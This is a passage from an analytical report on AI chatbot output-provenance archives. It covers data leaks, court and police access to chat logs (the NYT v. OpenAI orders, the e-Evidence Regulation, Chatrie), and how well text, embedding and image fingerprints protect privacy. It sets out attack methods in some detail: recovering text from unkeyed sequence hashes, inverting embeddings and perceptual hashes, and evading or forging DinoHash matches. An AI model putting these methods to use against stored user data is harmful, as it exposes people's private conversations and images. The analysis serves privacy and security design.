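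| Case | Deletion after 30 days | Outputs only | Fingerprints only | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No help: the logs went back about three weeks | Some: no prompts | Large | Only with keys kept outside the database |
| GenNomis | Helps only with older images | Little: the images did the harm | Large | Same |
| 302.ai | Helps only with older files | Some: no documents uploaded by customers | Large | Same |
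| Moore's planted secrets | Little: a thief can use a password at once | Large, unless the answer repeats the secret | Large for stored copies | No help against a reseller that handles readable prompts |
| Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats | Large, if the links expire too | Some | Impossible: readers need the text | No help: the pages were public |
| Character.AI sale | Large: only the last month would be left | Some: replies often repeat what the user confided | Large, but users would lose their histories | No help if the buyer receives the keys |

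Deleting text after 30 days would not have helped in the DeepSeek case, though it is the safeguard that least reduces an archive's usefulness for checking homework. A short retention period limits how much a thief can take in one visit, but it doesn't protect last week's conversations, and an intruder who stays for a year can copy each month's text before it is deleted.

Fingerprints do best in the table, but a chatbot company still needs readable text to run its service, so a fingerprint index would not have prevented any of these leaks. It would only have kept the provenance store from adding to them. This matters most for deleted and temporary chats, which have no other long-term copy.

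The protection encryption gives depends on who holds the keys. Disk encryption protects data if someone steals the hard drives. It would not have helped DeepSeek, because a database that answers queries from any visitor decrypts the data first. In a sale, the new owner normally gets the keys along with the data. The split key that Singhi and colleagues propose for their image registry would change this. If a regulator held one part, the buyer of a bankrupt provider's encrypted index couldn't read it without the regulator's cooperation.

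## How courts and police can reach stored outputs

Even if a provider protects its logs from theft, a court can order it to hand them over. The best-documented example is the lawsuit The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. The Times and publishers that later joined the suit argue that OpenAI trained its models on their articles and that ChatGPT reproduces them, and they want chat logs as evidence. A federal court in Manhattan first ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, then ordered it to hand over millions of others.

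### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. She refused, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

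It covered ChatGPT's free and paid consumer accounts, its Team accounts for small businesses, and most API traffic. It did not affect businesses with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to keep.

In June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If a provenance archive let users opt out, a court could infer the same about those who did.

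The two sides later agreed to end the duty from 26 September 2025, and the court approved the agreement on 9 October. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from certain listed accounts. OpenAI said in October that it still held some data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could open it.

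A similar order would greatly enlarge a provenance archive that deletes everything after 30 days. If deletion stopped for 136 days, the time between 13 May and 26 September, the archive would grow from the 90 billion answers estimated earlier to about 500 billion. Users would still be relying on the 30-day limit in the provider's unchanged retention policy, even though it no longer applied.

### The order to hand over 20 million chats

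The publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). In July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, chosen at random from December 2022 to November 2024, with personal details removed. The publishers accepted this as a start.

In October OpenAI offered instead to search the 20 million chats for text from the publishers' articles and hand over only the matches. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant chats.

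Wang rejected the offer on 7 November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that chats which reproduce no article could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) notes that when one side runs the search, the other cannot check whether it missed anything. A provenance service that promises to release only yes-or-no answers can hold teachers and editors to that limit, but an opponent in court may persuade a judge that testing the answers requires the underlying texts.

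Stein upheld the production order on 5 January 2026. He found that three measures sufficiently protected users: the cut from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of personal details, and a standing order that limits who may see evidence in the case. OpenAI had relied on an earlier ruling about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose calls were wiretapped. His ruling, as quoted by the law firm Pearl Cohen, said the users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI.

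OpenAI had warned Wang that the order would let anyone who sues an AI company demand tens of millions of conversations. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, it added that courts do not let people who sue Google search through millions of strangers' Gmail messages. The comparison is strong, but the chats in this case are direct evidence of what the product does, whereas a stranger's email is little evidence of how Gmail works. An output archive would also be direct evidence in almost any lawsuit about an AI system's behaviour. OpenAI also notes that Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations in a separate case.

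Removing personal details proved difficult. OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with 19 billion redactions. Wang mentioned 15.4 million chats at a hearing, which works out to over a thousand redactions per chat. She called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January. A chat about a custody dispute makes little sense without its names, places and dates, but keeping them may identify the family.

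### The dispute over deleted evidence

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, after removing personal details. With the earlier 20 million chats, this brought the total ordered to 108 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the two additional collections dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text.

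On 9 July the publishers accused OpenAI of destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it. They allege that the company deleted billions of consumer chats after the lawsuit began, including temporary chats and chats that users had removed themselves (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, and had to replace over a million chats in the 20-million sample because the originals were gone. They want the judge to instruct the jury that the logs contained, or would have shown, systematic copying of their articles.

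These are the publishers' allegations. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet.

Part of the dispute is whether OpenAI could search its logs at all. In May 2025 an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, declared that the company had no way to search a large set of outputs for particular content, and that building a tool to do so would be costly. The publishers say that OpenAI already had such tools and had searched its API logs for the examples of copying listed in the Times's complaint. They also say that OpenAI made tens of billions of older chats unsearchable by compressing them.

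A provider with a provenance archive could not make Monaco's argument, because it would have built the kind of system he described and would be running it every day for teachers. Courts weigh the burden of producing evidence against its value, so an archive that makes searching easy also makes an order to search easier to justify.

### What a promise to delete is worth

In 2025, a newspaper's copyright lawsuit triggered the legal exception in OpenAI's retention policy for millions of people who had no part in the case, and probably few of them expected this. Even without a court order, a US company that expects to be sued must stop deleting relevant records. A provider facing dozens of lawsuits has good reason to keep more data than it needs to, since it could lose a case by deleting the wrong data.

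If the publishers' allegations are true, some chats that users deleted were erased, and OpenAI may be penalized for it. Otherwise, the company kept those chats against the users' wishes. It could satisfy both the court and its users only for conversations it had never stored.

OpenAI said in November 2025 that it planned to encrypt messages with keys held on users' devices, so that even the company could not read them. A readable output archive would undo much of that protection, because it would keep an unencrypted copy of each answer.

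### How police in the United States get chat records

Police have several tools under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law written for telephone and email services. A preservation request requires a company to keep its existing records for 90 days, and police can renew it for another 90 without asking a judge. Police can use a subpoena, which prosecutors can usually obtain without a judge's approval, to get basic details such as a customer's name, payment method and login times. They generally need a search warrant to read the conversations, which requires a judge to find probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the records contain evidence of a crime.

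Courts have not settled whether the Act covers chatbots, but OpenAI's published policy requires a warrant for chat content. Providers can also voluntarily disclose records in a life-threatening emergency.

The preservation request matters most for an archive that deletes entries after 30 days. Police who send one on day 29 could keep an entry from being deleted for seven months while they prepare a warrant.

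In October 2025 Forbes reported the first publicly known warrant used to ask OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. Homeland Security agents were investigating a man they believed ran child-abuse sites on the dark web. He told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts, one of which asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant may not have been necessary, because the agents had already gathered enough from the man's other remarks to identify a suspect. But the case shows that investigators thought of tracing text to an account before any provider offered a service for checking text against its logs.

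Such requests were still rare at that point. OpenAI reported 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts, according to Forbes. Those figures are two years old and a poor guide to demand in 2026. Google's experience suggests how quickly demand can rise once police learn that a company holds a useful database. In 2018 Google received 982 geofence warrants, which ask for every phone near a place at a given time. In 2020 it received 11,554.

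### The European rules since August 2026

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets a prosecutor or judge in one member state send an order directly to a provider's representative in another, where police previously had to ask the other country's authorities for help. The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. If it fails to comply, it can face a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. Authorities can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days, and can extend this by 30 days.

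A prosecutor can demand subscriber details for any criminal offence. A judge must approve demands for the content of messages, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, although certain crimes such as child sexual abuse qualify whatever the maximum sentence. American companies that offer services in the EU must also comply with these demands.

Whether the Regulation covers chatbots is open to argument. It applies to services that store data for their users, if storage is a defining part of the service. Saved chat histories may meet that test. A provenance archive is a harder case because the provider keeps it for outsiders who want to check content. But if saved histories bring the chatbot under the Regulation, the provider would struggle to argue that the archived copy is exempt.

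The Regulation does not require anyone to store data in case police need it later, so a German prosecutor can demand only the outputs that a provider has kept.

### From a text to an account

Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* contrasts ordinary warrants, which start with a suspect, with geofence warrants, which start with a place and time and lead to people. Keyword warrants work like geofence warrants. After an arson attack killed five members of a family in Denver in 2020, police asked Google who had searched for the house's address in the preceding two weeks. Google's answer led them to three teenagers.

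A provenance index suits this kind of search because it is built to find a stored output from a piece of text. If each entry is linked to an account, a court could order the provider to search for a threatening letter and identify the account that generated it. Two users rarely get the same 300 words, so the result would usually be more precise than that of a geofence search, which can return many people who passed a bank in the same hour.

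That precision can mislead police about who wrote the text because, as with the tenant's letter, the system may only have corrected somebody else's words. If a woman receives a threatening letter and has a chatbot correct its spelling so that she can show it to a lawyer, a search for the letter leads to her account. Her account may be the only match if the sender wrote the letter without AI.

Police might not need a warrant to learn that a provider's system produced a letter. If the provider lets outsiders run provenance checks, an officer could submit the letter as any editor would. A match could then supply the probable cause for a warrant to identify the account. Restricting access to teachers and journalists would prevent this only if the provider can tell who is asking.

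#### The Chatrie decision

The US Supreme Court ruled on geofence warrants in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, a warrant required Google to provide data on phones that had been within 150 metres of it. Google first gave the police data on 19 phones without names. The police narrowed these to nine and then to three, and Google identified the three owners, including Okello Chatrie.

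The Court held, by six votes to three, that police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose that protection for information they hand to a company, and stressed that users had to switch on Google's Location History themselves. As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, Justice Elena Kagan answered that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do".

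The Court did not discuss chatbot companies' records, which differ from location data. But the argument about opting in applies well to them, since somebody who left a logging setting on has made no clearer choice than Chatrie did. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for different reasons, compared the location records to an electronic diary, and that comparison fits a record of somebody's conversations even better.

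The ruling is in tension with Stein's remark that ChatGPT users voluntarily disclosed their chats. It doesn't overturn his order, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, and the publishers are private parties seeking evidence for a civil lawsuit. The same chat may therefore have stronger protection from the police than from a newspaper's lawyers.

In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the reverse-search warrant was valid, and sent that question back to the lower court. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether police can draft a valid geofence warrant, and that the decision may also affect warrants for search terms. Other courts had already split on reverse searches. In 2024 a federal appeals court covering Texas held that geofence warrants are unconstitutional because Google has to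 search hundreds of millions of accounts to find a few. In December 2025 the lead opinion in a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case found no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches, a view that is harder to defend after *Chatrie*.

The Texas court's objection would apply to an output archive, because every search compares the text with everyone's entries. Police could reply that a computer does the comparing and nobody reads the entries that do not match. That reply is stronger for an index of codes than for an archive of readable text, which an officer or engineer could browse.

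Google had meanwhile moved Location History from its servers to users' phones. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, pointed out that a geofence warrant sent to Google would now yield nothing.

### What an order could extract from four designs

The table assumes the log is the provider's only record. It shows what an order could obtain if it starts from a known account or a text, or if an opponent in a lawsuit demands a large sample.

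| Log | Starting from an account | Starting from a text | Bulk demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log with prompts, outputs and accounts | Every question and answer, with times | The account, the prompt and the time | Readable conversations |
| Outputs without accounts | Nothing listed under the account, but any output that contains the person's name | The stored text and its time | Readable answers |
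| Fingerprints with accounts | How often and when the person used the system, and whether a guessed text is among the outputs | The account and the time | Codes that the opponent can test its own texts against |
| Fingerprints without accounts | Nothing | Yes or no, and the time | The same kind of codes, linked to nobody |

Storing fingerprints of outputs linked to accounts gives almost no protection against a reverse search. Police who already have a threatening letter need only the name of the user who generated it, and this design supplies that as readily as a full log. Storing the outputs without accounts hides the user's identity from a simple lookup but leaves all the text readable, so a search for a woman's name and street would still find the letters she had drafted.

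In the Times's case, fingerprints would have kept strangers from reading users' chats. The publishers could have computed fingerprints of their own articles and counted the matches. But this resembles the search that OpenAI offered and Wang refused, so a court might decide that fingerprints are insufficient evidence and order the provider to start keeping readable outputs for a while. The May 2025 order covered only data that OpenAI already stored and would otherwise have deleted, and a provider could argue that having to create new records is a much heavier demand.

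#### What the time of an entry gives away

Leaving the account out of a log entry does little to protect a user whose chat history still exists, because police can have the provider match the entry to that history.

A deleted chat offers more protection, but the exact time may still be enough to identify its author. At three billion answers a day, a provider produces about 35,000 every second. If the company records when each account was active, one timestamp narrows the search to about 35,000 accounts. Suppose the author used the service to write two threatening letters, each with its own timestamp. If a billion people used the service evenly over time, chance alone would put only about one other account on both lists (35,000 × 35,000 / 1 billion ≈ 1.2). Heavy users and shared time zones would add more accounts, but a third letter would probably be enough to identify the author.

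Storing only the date removes most of this information, since a single day's list would include a large share of all users. It would also weaken the evidence in a dispute over whether a student's essay or the chatbot's paraphrase of it came first. A provider could keep the exact time and release only whether the entry came before or after a given moment, but a court could order the provider to disclose the time itself.

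### Crimes solved and people cleared

The people who want these records often have good reasons. The Denver police had few other leads when they turned to Google, and a geofence warrant led investigators to Chatrie. A log that links outputs to accounts could lead police to a blackmailer who has a chatbot write his messages, or to somebody who uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a classmate.

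Even an index that doesn't link outputs to accounts would have some use in cases involving images of child abuse. Investigators could use it to find out which company's system made a picture and send the warrant there, and the company would learn that its filters had failed. A match might also spare investigators from searching for a child who does not exist, but they would have to be careful, because image generators can also alter photographs of real children.

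Records can also clear people. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats and had to leave the school while the district investigated. In April the Baltimore County police announced that the recording was an AI fake and arrested the school's athletic director.

If the company whose tool made the recording had kept audio fingerprints, and the police had known which company to ask, a search that returned only a match and a date could have cleared the principal within days. The user's account mattered for finding the culprit, which the police did by tracing the email address that had sent the recording.

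## Whether fingerprints can replace the stored content

The search that could have cleared the Pikesville principal needed only a fingerprint of the recording. But a fingerprint that still matches after someone edits the content has to preserve some information about it, and a thief can use that information.

### Exact hashes

An exact hash reveals the least about the text. SHA-256, a standard function, turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters. For "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the code begins d7a8fbb307d78094. Changing the last word to "cog" produces a code that begins e4c4d8f3bf76b692, and the other 48 characters are also unrelated. The search would therefore miss a 600-word essay if a student had changed one word.

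Even text copied without deliberate changes can fail to match its stored hash, because word processors replace straight quotation marks with curly ones. A provider can fix this by removing punctuation and spaces and converting capitals to lowercase before it computes the hash, but this doesn't help when a word has changed.

A 32-byte fingerprint for each of the 90 billion answers in a 30-day store would take up about 2.9 terabytes, compared with 225 terabytes for the text.

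The EU Code of Practice uses exact hashes to identify what a detection tool checked, a task that suits them. People who check content with a signatory's tool can ask for a digitally signed result, which must include a hash of what they submitted. With that result, a school can prove which version of an essay the provider checked.

### Hashes of overlapping word sequences

A provider can tolerate small edits by hashing pieces of the text. The 14-word sentence "Rival alliances turned a local crisis in the Balkans into a general European war" contains ten overlapping five-word sequences, beginning with "Rival alliances turned a local" and "alliances turned a local crisis". If a student changes "local" to "regional", the five sequences containing it stop matching and the other five still match. In a 600-word essay, the same change would break only 5 of 596 sequences.

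The fingerprinted word sequences have to overlap. If the provider split the text into separate five-word blocks, a student could add one word at the start and shift every block, so none of the fingerprints would match.

If a student changes a fraction p of the words at random, each five-word sequence survives with probability (1 − p)⁵. That leaves 77% of the sequences when 5% of the words change, and 33% when 20% change. Krishna and colleagues' heaviest paraphrases changed 60% of the words, which would leave only 1% of the sequences, or about three in a 300-word answer. Two people writing independently about the same war could easily share three phrases of that length, so the search can't distinguish the paraphrase from honest work. Real paraphrases keep names and quotations, which preserves a few more sequences, but they also reorder words, which breaks others.

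Shorter sequences are more likely to survive, but they are weaker evidence of where a text came from. About 19 of 298 three-word sequences would remain, and phrases like "at the end" appear in everybody's writing.

The provider also has to record which answer each sequence came from. Otherwise, every phrase an honest student shares with any of thousands of stored essays would count against her.

#### Hashing single words

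The word-overlap search that Krishna and colleagues tested still catches such paraphrases because it compares single words regardless of order. It only checks whether two words are the same, so a provider could hash each word separately, discard the order and search the hashes for paraphrases as accurately as it could search a readable archive.

Without further protection, this index would hide almost nothing. A thief could hash a dictionary of 500,000 words in about a second and see which words each answer contains. A list that includes "miscarriage", "dismissal" and a surname reveals most of what a letter says, even out of order.

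### Guessing attacks and secret keys

Someone who steals the index of hashes can test guesses against it, even though a good hash function can't be reversed. Suppose a company's chatbot writes dismissal notices with fixed wording, changing only the name and date. With 5,000 employees and 250 working days, there are 1.25 million possible notices, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second. By comparing those hashes with the index, the thief would learn who lost their job and when.

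Long, free-form answers are safe from this attack if the provider stores one hash for the whole text. Even if each word of a 300-word answer had only two plausible options, an attacker would have up to 2³⁰⁰ versions to try.

Hashes of overlapping sequences lose that protection, because a thief can guess one word at a time. A thief who has found "I am writing to inform" in the index knows the first four words of the next sequence and can try 50,000 words in the fifth place until one matches. Repeating this for 300 words takes about 15 million guesses. In a very large store, common phrases have many continuations, but the record of which answer each sequence came from removes most of the ambiguity. Unless the hashes use a secret key, the thief can recover nearly the whole text from the index.

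A provider can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash, so that a thief who copies the index but not the key can't test guesses against it. The teacher's computer can still send the provider an ordinary hash of the essay, and the provider then applies its key to that hash and looks up the result. If the provider changes its key every month and destroys the old ones on schedule, expired entries in forgotten backups also become unusable.

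The key doesn't protect users from anyone who holds it or can make the holder use it, including the provider's staff, a court, or a company that buys the provider in bankruptcy. It also doesn't stop people from submitting guesses through the checking service, where only a limit on queries would slow them down.

Identical inputs still produce identical codes, which matters most for an index of single words. The code that appears most often will stand for "the", and a thief with a large sample of ordinary English could identify other common words by how often their codes occur and which codes appear beside them. Rare surnames would be much harder to recover, so the thief might learn that a woman lost her job after a miscarriage without learning who she was.

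### Embeddings

An embedding also changes little under most paraphrasing, because it represents what a text means. Research increasingly suggests that embeddings retain some of the wording too, though many companies assume they don't and treat them as safe to store.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) recounts that the earliest attack recovered only an unordered set of words. In 2023, Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts (about 24 words) in their best result. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports that figure and applies the same attack to newer commercial models.

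The attacker trains two language models on millions of texts and their embeddings. The first makes a rough guess at the text behind a stolen embedding. The attacker embeds that guess, and the second model writes a better one using the guessed text, both embeddings and the difference between them. This repeats until the guess stops getting closer to the stolen embedding. Elaasar and Lopes trained on 8.8 million web passages and allowed up to five rounds of correction. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, training took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, after which the attack works on any embedding from that model.

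The test covered 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the percentage that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base (open model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
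| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The high figure for health is probably due partly to stock phrasing, since many such questions begin "What are the symptoms of". But the attack needed information from the embedding to recover which disease came next. The texts were prompts that people might type, not patients' records.

Inexact recoveries of ordinary prose were usually close to the original, scoring above 87 out of 100 on a measure of similarity in meaning. A sentence can score highly on that measure even with the wrong drug or name, and Elaasar and Lopes did not count how many names and numbers were recovered correctly.

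A 375-word chatbot answer is about thirty times as long as these test texts, but its embedding is no bigger. An attacker would probably recover something like a summary rather than the exact words, but even a summary would reveal private information if the answer were a letter about an illness. If a provider embeds each passage separately to catch AI paragraphs inside a student's own essay, detection improves, but a leak of the index does more harm because short passages are the easiest to recover.

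#### Whether a provider can protect its embeddings

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) surveys the attacks and finds that each needs either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. These requirements have been shrinking. ALGEN (2025) works with a small number of stolen embeddings by learning to translate them into those of the attacker's own model. Zero2Text (2026) needs no training. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding.

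Even if a provider kept its embedding model private, a thief who had used the chatbot before the theft would already have some of the indexed texts, and could use the entries' timestamps to find the matching embeddings.

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes two defences, adding random noise to the embeddings and multiplying them by a secret factor. Noise strong enough to hide the wording will probably also push a paraphrase's embedding away from the original's, making the paraphrase harder to detect. If the secret factor is a single number, an attacker can cancel it by rescaling every embedding to the same length.

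An ordinary keyed hash would not help, because it destroys the similarity between embeddings that the search relies on. The provider could instead apply one secret rotation to all its embeddings, which leaves the angles between them unchanged. But anyone who knows enough of the original embeddings can work out the rotation with simple algebra. If each embedding has 768 numbers, 768 suitable examples are enough, and a few months of ordinary chatbot use would produce that many.

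### Recovering pictures from perceptual hashes

Perceptual hashes are much smaller than embeddings but also leak information about the original image. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues attacked four of them: the simple aHash, Meta's PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash (*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, 2024). They trained an image generator on only 1,000 celebrity portraits paired with their hashes. Training took about 86 hours on a 2015 graphics processor. Given the hash of a new portrait, the generator produced an image that often matched the original's hair, face shape and some of its background.

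The reconstructed images look more convincing than their scores. Hawkes and colleagues scored each reconstruction by hashing it and counting how many bits matched the original's hash. Reconstructions from PDQ hashes, scored with PDQ, matched on 54.8% of bits on average. Two unrelated hashes already agree on about half their bits, yet the paper treats 50% as recovering half of the image's features. Reconstructions from PhotoDNA, which has the longest codes, scored 61.3% on the same scale. The generator was also trained only on faces, so it would have produced a face from any hash.

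An index of a provider's whole output would contain landscapes, logos and cartoons as well as faces, so a thief would first have to work out what kind of picture each code stood for. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) notes that earlier researchers could tell from a NeuralHash code what sort of object an image showed, while another study found that PhotoDNA resisted this.

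*Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) describes a different attack, which reconstructs images like those used to train a hashing model. The attack threatens users only if the provider trained the hashing model on their images.

Hawkes and colleagues studied Take It Down, a service that helps people remove sexual images of themselves taken when they were under 18. It computes a PDQ hash on the person's device and never receives the picture. Its website said that nobody could recreate an image from the hash. The researchers told the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the service, that this was wrong, and wrote twice in 2023 without getting an answer. An AI provider that told users it kept "only fingerprints" of their images would be making much the same claim.

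The researchers recommend treating a perceptual hash almost as carefully as the image itself. In a registry of generated images, the people most at risk are probably those who upload their own photographs for editing, since a rough likeness of an invented face, reconstructed from a hash, harms nobody.

### How DinoHash works

DinoHash, the perceptual hash that Singhi and colleagues designed for their image registry, reduces a picture to 96 bits, or 12 bytes. It first runs the picture through DINOv2, a network trained to give similar outputs for an image before and after cropping, blurring or a change of colour. A statistical step condenses DINOv2's 768 output numbers to 96 that are uncorrelated across the training images. Each positive number then becomes a 1, and the rest become 0.

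The system compares two images by counting the bits that differ between their codes. An unaltered copy differs in none, and two unrelated images should differ in about 48. With a threshold of eight, which Singhi and colleagues give as an example, two images match if at least 88 of the 96 bits agree. A billion such codes would fit in 12 gigabytes.

They tested the hash on 1 million AI-generated images from DiffusionDB, a public collection. To imitate a screenshot, they cropped 20% from each side, leaving 36% of the picture's area, and compressed the rest heavily. They then changed the brightness or contrast, blurred the image or applied a smoothing filter. Finally, they blanked out a square and printed ten random characters across the picture.

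All the methods handled changes in brightness and contrast about equally well. Overall, DinoHash kept more bits intact than NeuralHash or Stable Signature, a watermark from Meta. Singhi and colleagues report an average gain of 12% over earlier methods.

Fingerprints can keep most of their bits on average and still miss many copies. If 90% of the bits survived on average, about ten would differ, and a threshold of eight differing bits would miss more than half of the copies. The provider would have to raise the threshold, which makes false matches more likely.

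#### Deliberate attacks on the hash

Singhi and colleagues also tried to defeat the hash by changing each colour value in an image by at most 4 steps out of 255, which people would barely notice. They assumed an attacker with full access to the hashing model. DinoHash scored 62.0% and NeuralHash 0.1%. With changes of up to 8 steps, the scores were 64.8% and 0.0%.

The paper labels these figures only as "performance". If they give the share of images that the search still recognises, an attacker can hide almost four images in ten from DinoHash and practically all of them from NeuralHash. If they give the share of bits that stay the same, DinoHash does far worse, because 62% of 96 bits leaves about 36 that differ in a typical image, well over the threshold of eight. The first reading is somewhat more likely, because the paper discusses attack success rates nearby. Either way, DinoHash is the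 stronger of the two, but a determined person can often get around it.

An attacker might also try to create a false match, for example to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. He can generate an image with the provider's tool, compute that image's hash himself and then alter the photograph until the photograph's hash is close enough to match. Singhi and colleagues consider false matches of this kind impossible in their system because encryption hides the stored hashes, but the attacker doesn't need to see the registry.

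An even easier way is for him to upload the photograph to the provider's image editor and ask for a trivial change, as the teacher did to frame a student. The untouched original will then match the edited version in the registry. Anyone who uses AI to brighten a holiday photograph will create the same kind of match by accident. A provider could leave lightly edited uploads out of its index, but it would then miss real photographs that someone has altered slightly to mislead, for example by changing the wording on a protester's sign.

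### How often unrelated images would match

Singhi and colleagues calculated their false positive rate from a formula, because they considered it too small to measure. If each bit of a hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the bits are independent, the chance that two unrelated images differ in at most t of 96 bits is

P = [C(96,0) + C(96,1) + … + C(96,t)] / 2⁹⁶

where C(96,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. For t = 8, the sum is about 1.46 × 10¹¹ and 2⁹⁶ is about 7.9 × 10²⁸, so P is about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸. Searching a trillion stored hashes for one photograph would produce a false match about twice in a million searches. That would make false accusations vanishingly rare.

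Real images violate the assumption of independence. The statistical step removes correlations only on average over the training images, and uncorrelated bits can still depend on one another in more complicated ways. Real collections also contain many similar images. For example, thousands of people photograph the Eiffel Tower from the same lawn, and thousands more ask an image generator for that view. DINOv2 encodes what an image shows, so it gives these pictures similar numbers, and their hashes will differ in far fewer than 48 bits.

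A small amount of dependence between bits makes false matches far more likely. Suppose the 96 bits came in 48 pairs and the two bits of each pair were always equal. Two unrelated images would then differ in at most eight bits whenever they differed in at most four pairs. The chance of that is 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 400 million times higher than if all 96 bits were independent.

A benchmark by a provenance company provides better evidence. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested 35 fingerprinting methods on images, audio and video, with up to 98,985 images in the registry. They set each threshold by measuring false matches on unregistered images. When they allowed one false match in 10 million comparisons, the best method recognised 75.5% of altered images, but its training data ruled out commercial use. DINOv2,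 the best method that companies could freely use, recognised 65.0%.

The table shows how many false matches a single search would produce on average under four assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance per comparison | Registry of 1 billion images | Registry of 1 trillion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bits, up to 8 differ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000000002 | 0.000002 |
| Bits in identical pairs, up to 8 differ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.8 | 760 |
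| Independent bits, up to 20 differ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 | 3,700 |
| Rate allowed in the benchmark | 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 100,000 |

The researchers chose the benchmark's false-match rate, so the result does not show that DinoHash would do this badly at its strict setting. But published measurements are still far from what a large provider needs. To wrongly flag no more than 1% of human-made pictures with a registry of a billion images, a system can allow only about one false match in 100 billion comparisons, which is 10,000 times stricter than the benchmark's rate.

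Singhi and colleagues could have tested their formula much further. Their million images make about 500 billion pairs, and an ordinary server could compare the 96-bit codes for all of them in minutes. A test against human-made photographs would be even more useful, because a false match would do harm by labeling one of them AI-generated.

Kazempourradi and colleagues found that near-copies in a product catalogue caused most of the false matches. For example, one shop's photograph of a white mug on a white background looks much like another's. They also checked each candidate match by lining up the details of the two images, the usual way to confirm a copy, but this didn't improve detection at the same rate of false matches. So a provider can't count on that step to remove the errors. A person could compare the two images, but only if the provider had kept the original.

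### What this means for each medium

The European Commission's Code suggests logging for text and fingerprints for audio and visual content. On detection, the evidence supports that division.

#### Images

A 12-byte fingerprint can find most copies of an image that people have cropped, compressed or filtered in ordinary ways, and storing the images in readable form would add little to the search. The Code's advice therefore works for images as long as the provider treats a match as a lead. A teacher checking a picture would need other evidence before accusing anyone, particularly if the picture shows a common subject.

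The Code also requires a watermark in images, which can change their fingerprints. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested ISCC, an open standard for fingerprints, and found that 62.0% of images no longer matched their own earlier fingerprint after watermarking. A provider should therefore compute the fingerprint after it adds the watermark.

Watermarking and fingerprinting together recognised 69% of the altered images in one experiment. Each method recognised some images that the other missed.

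#### Audio and video

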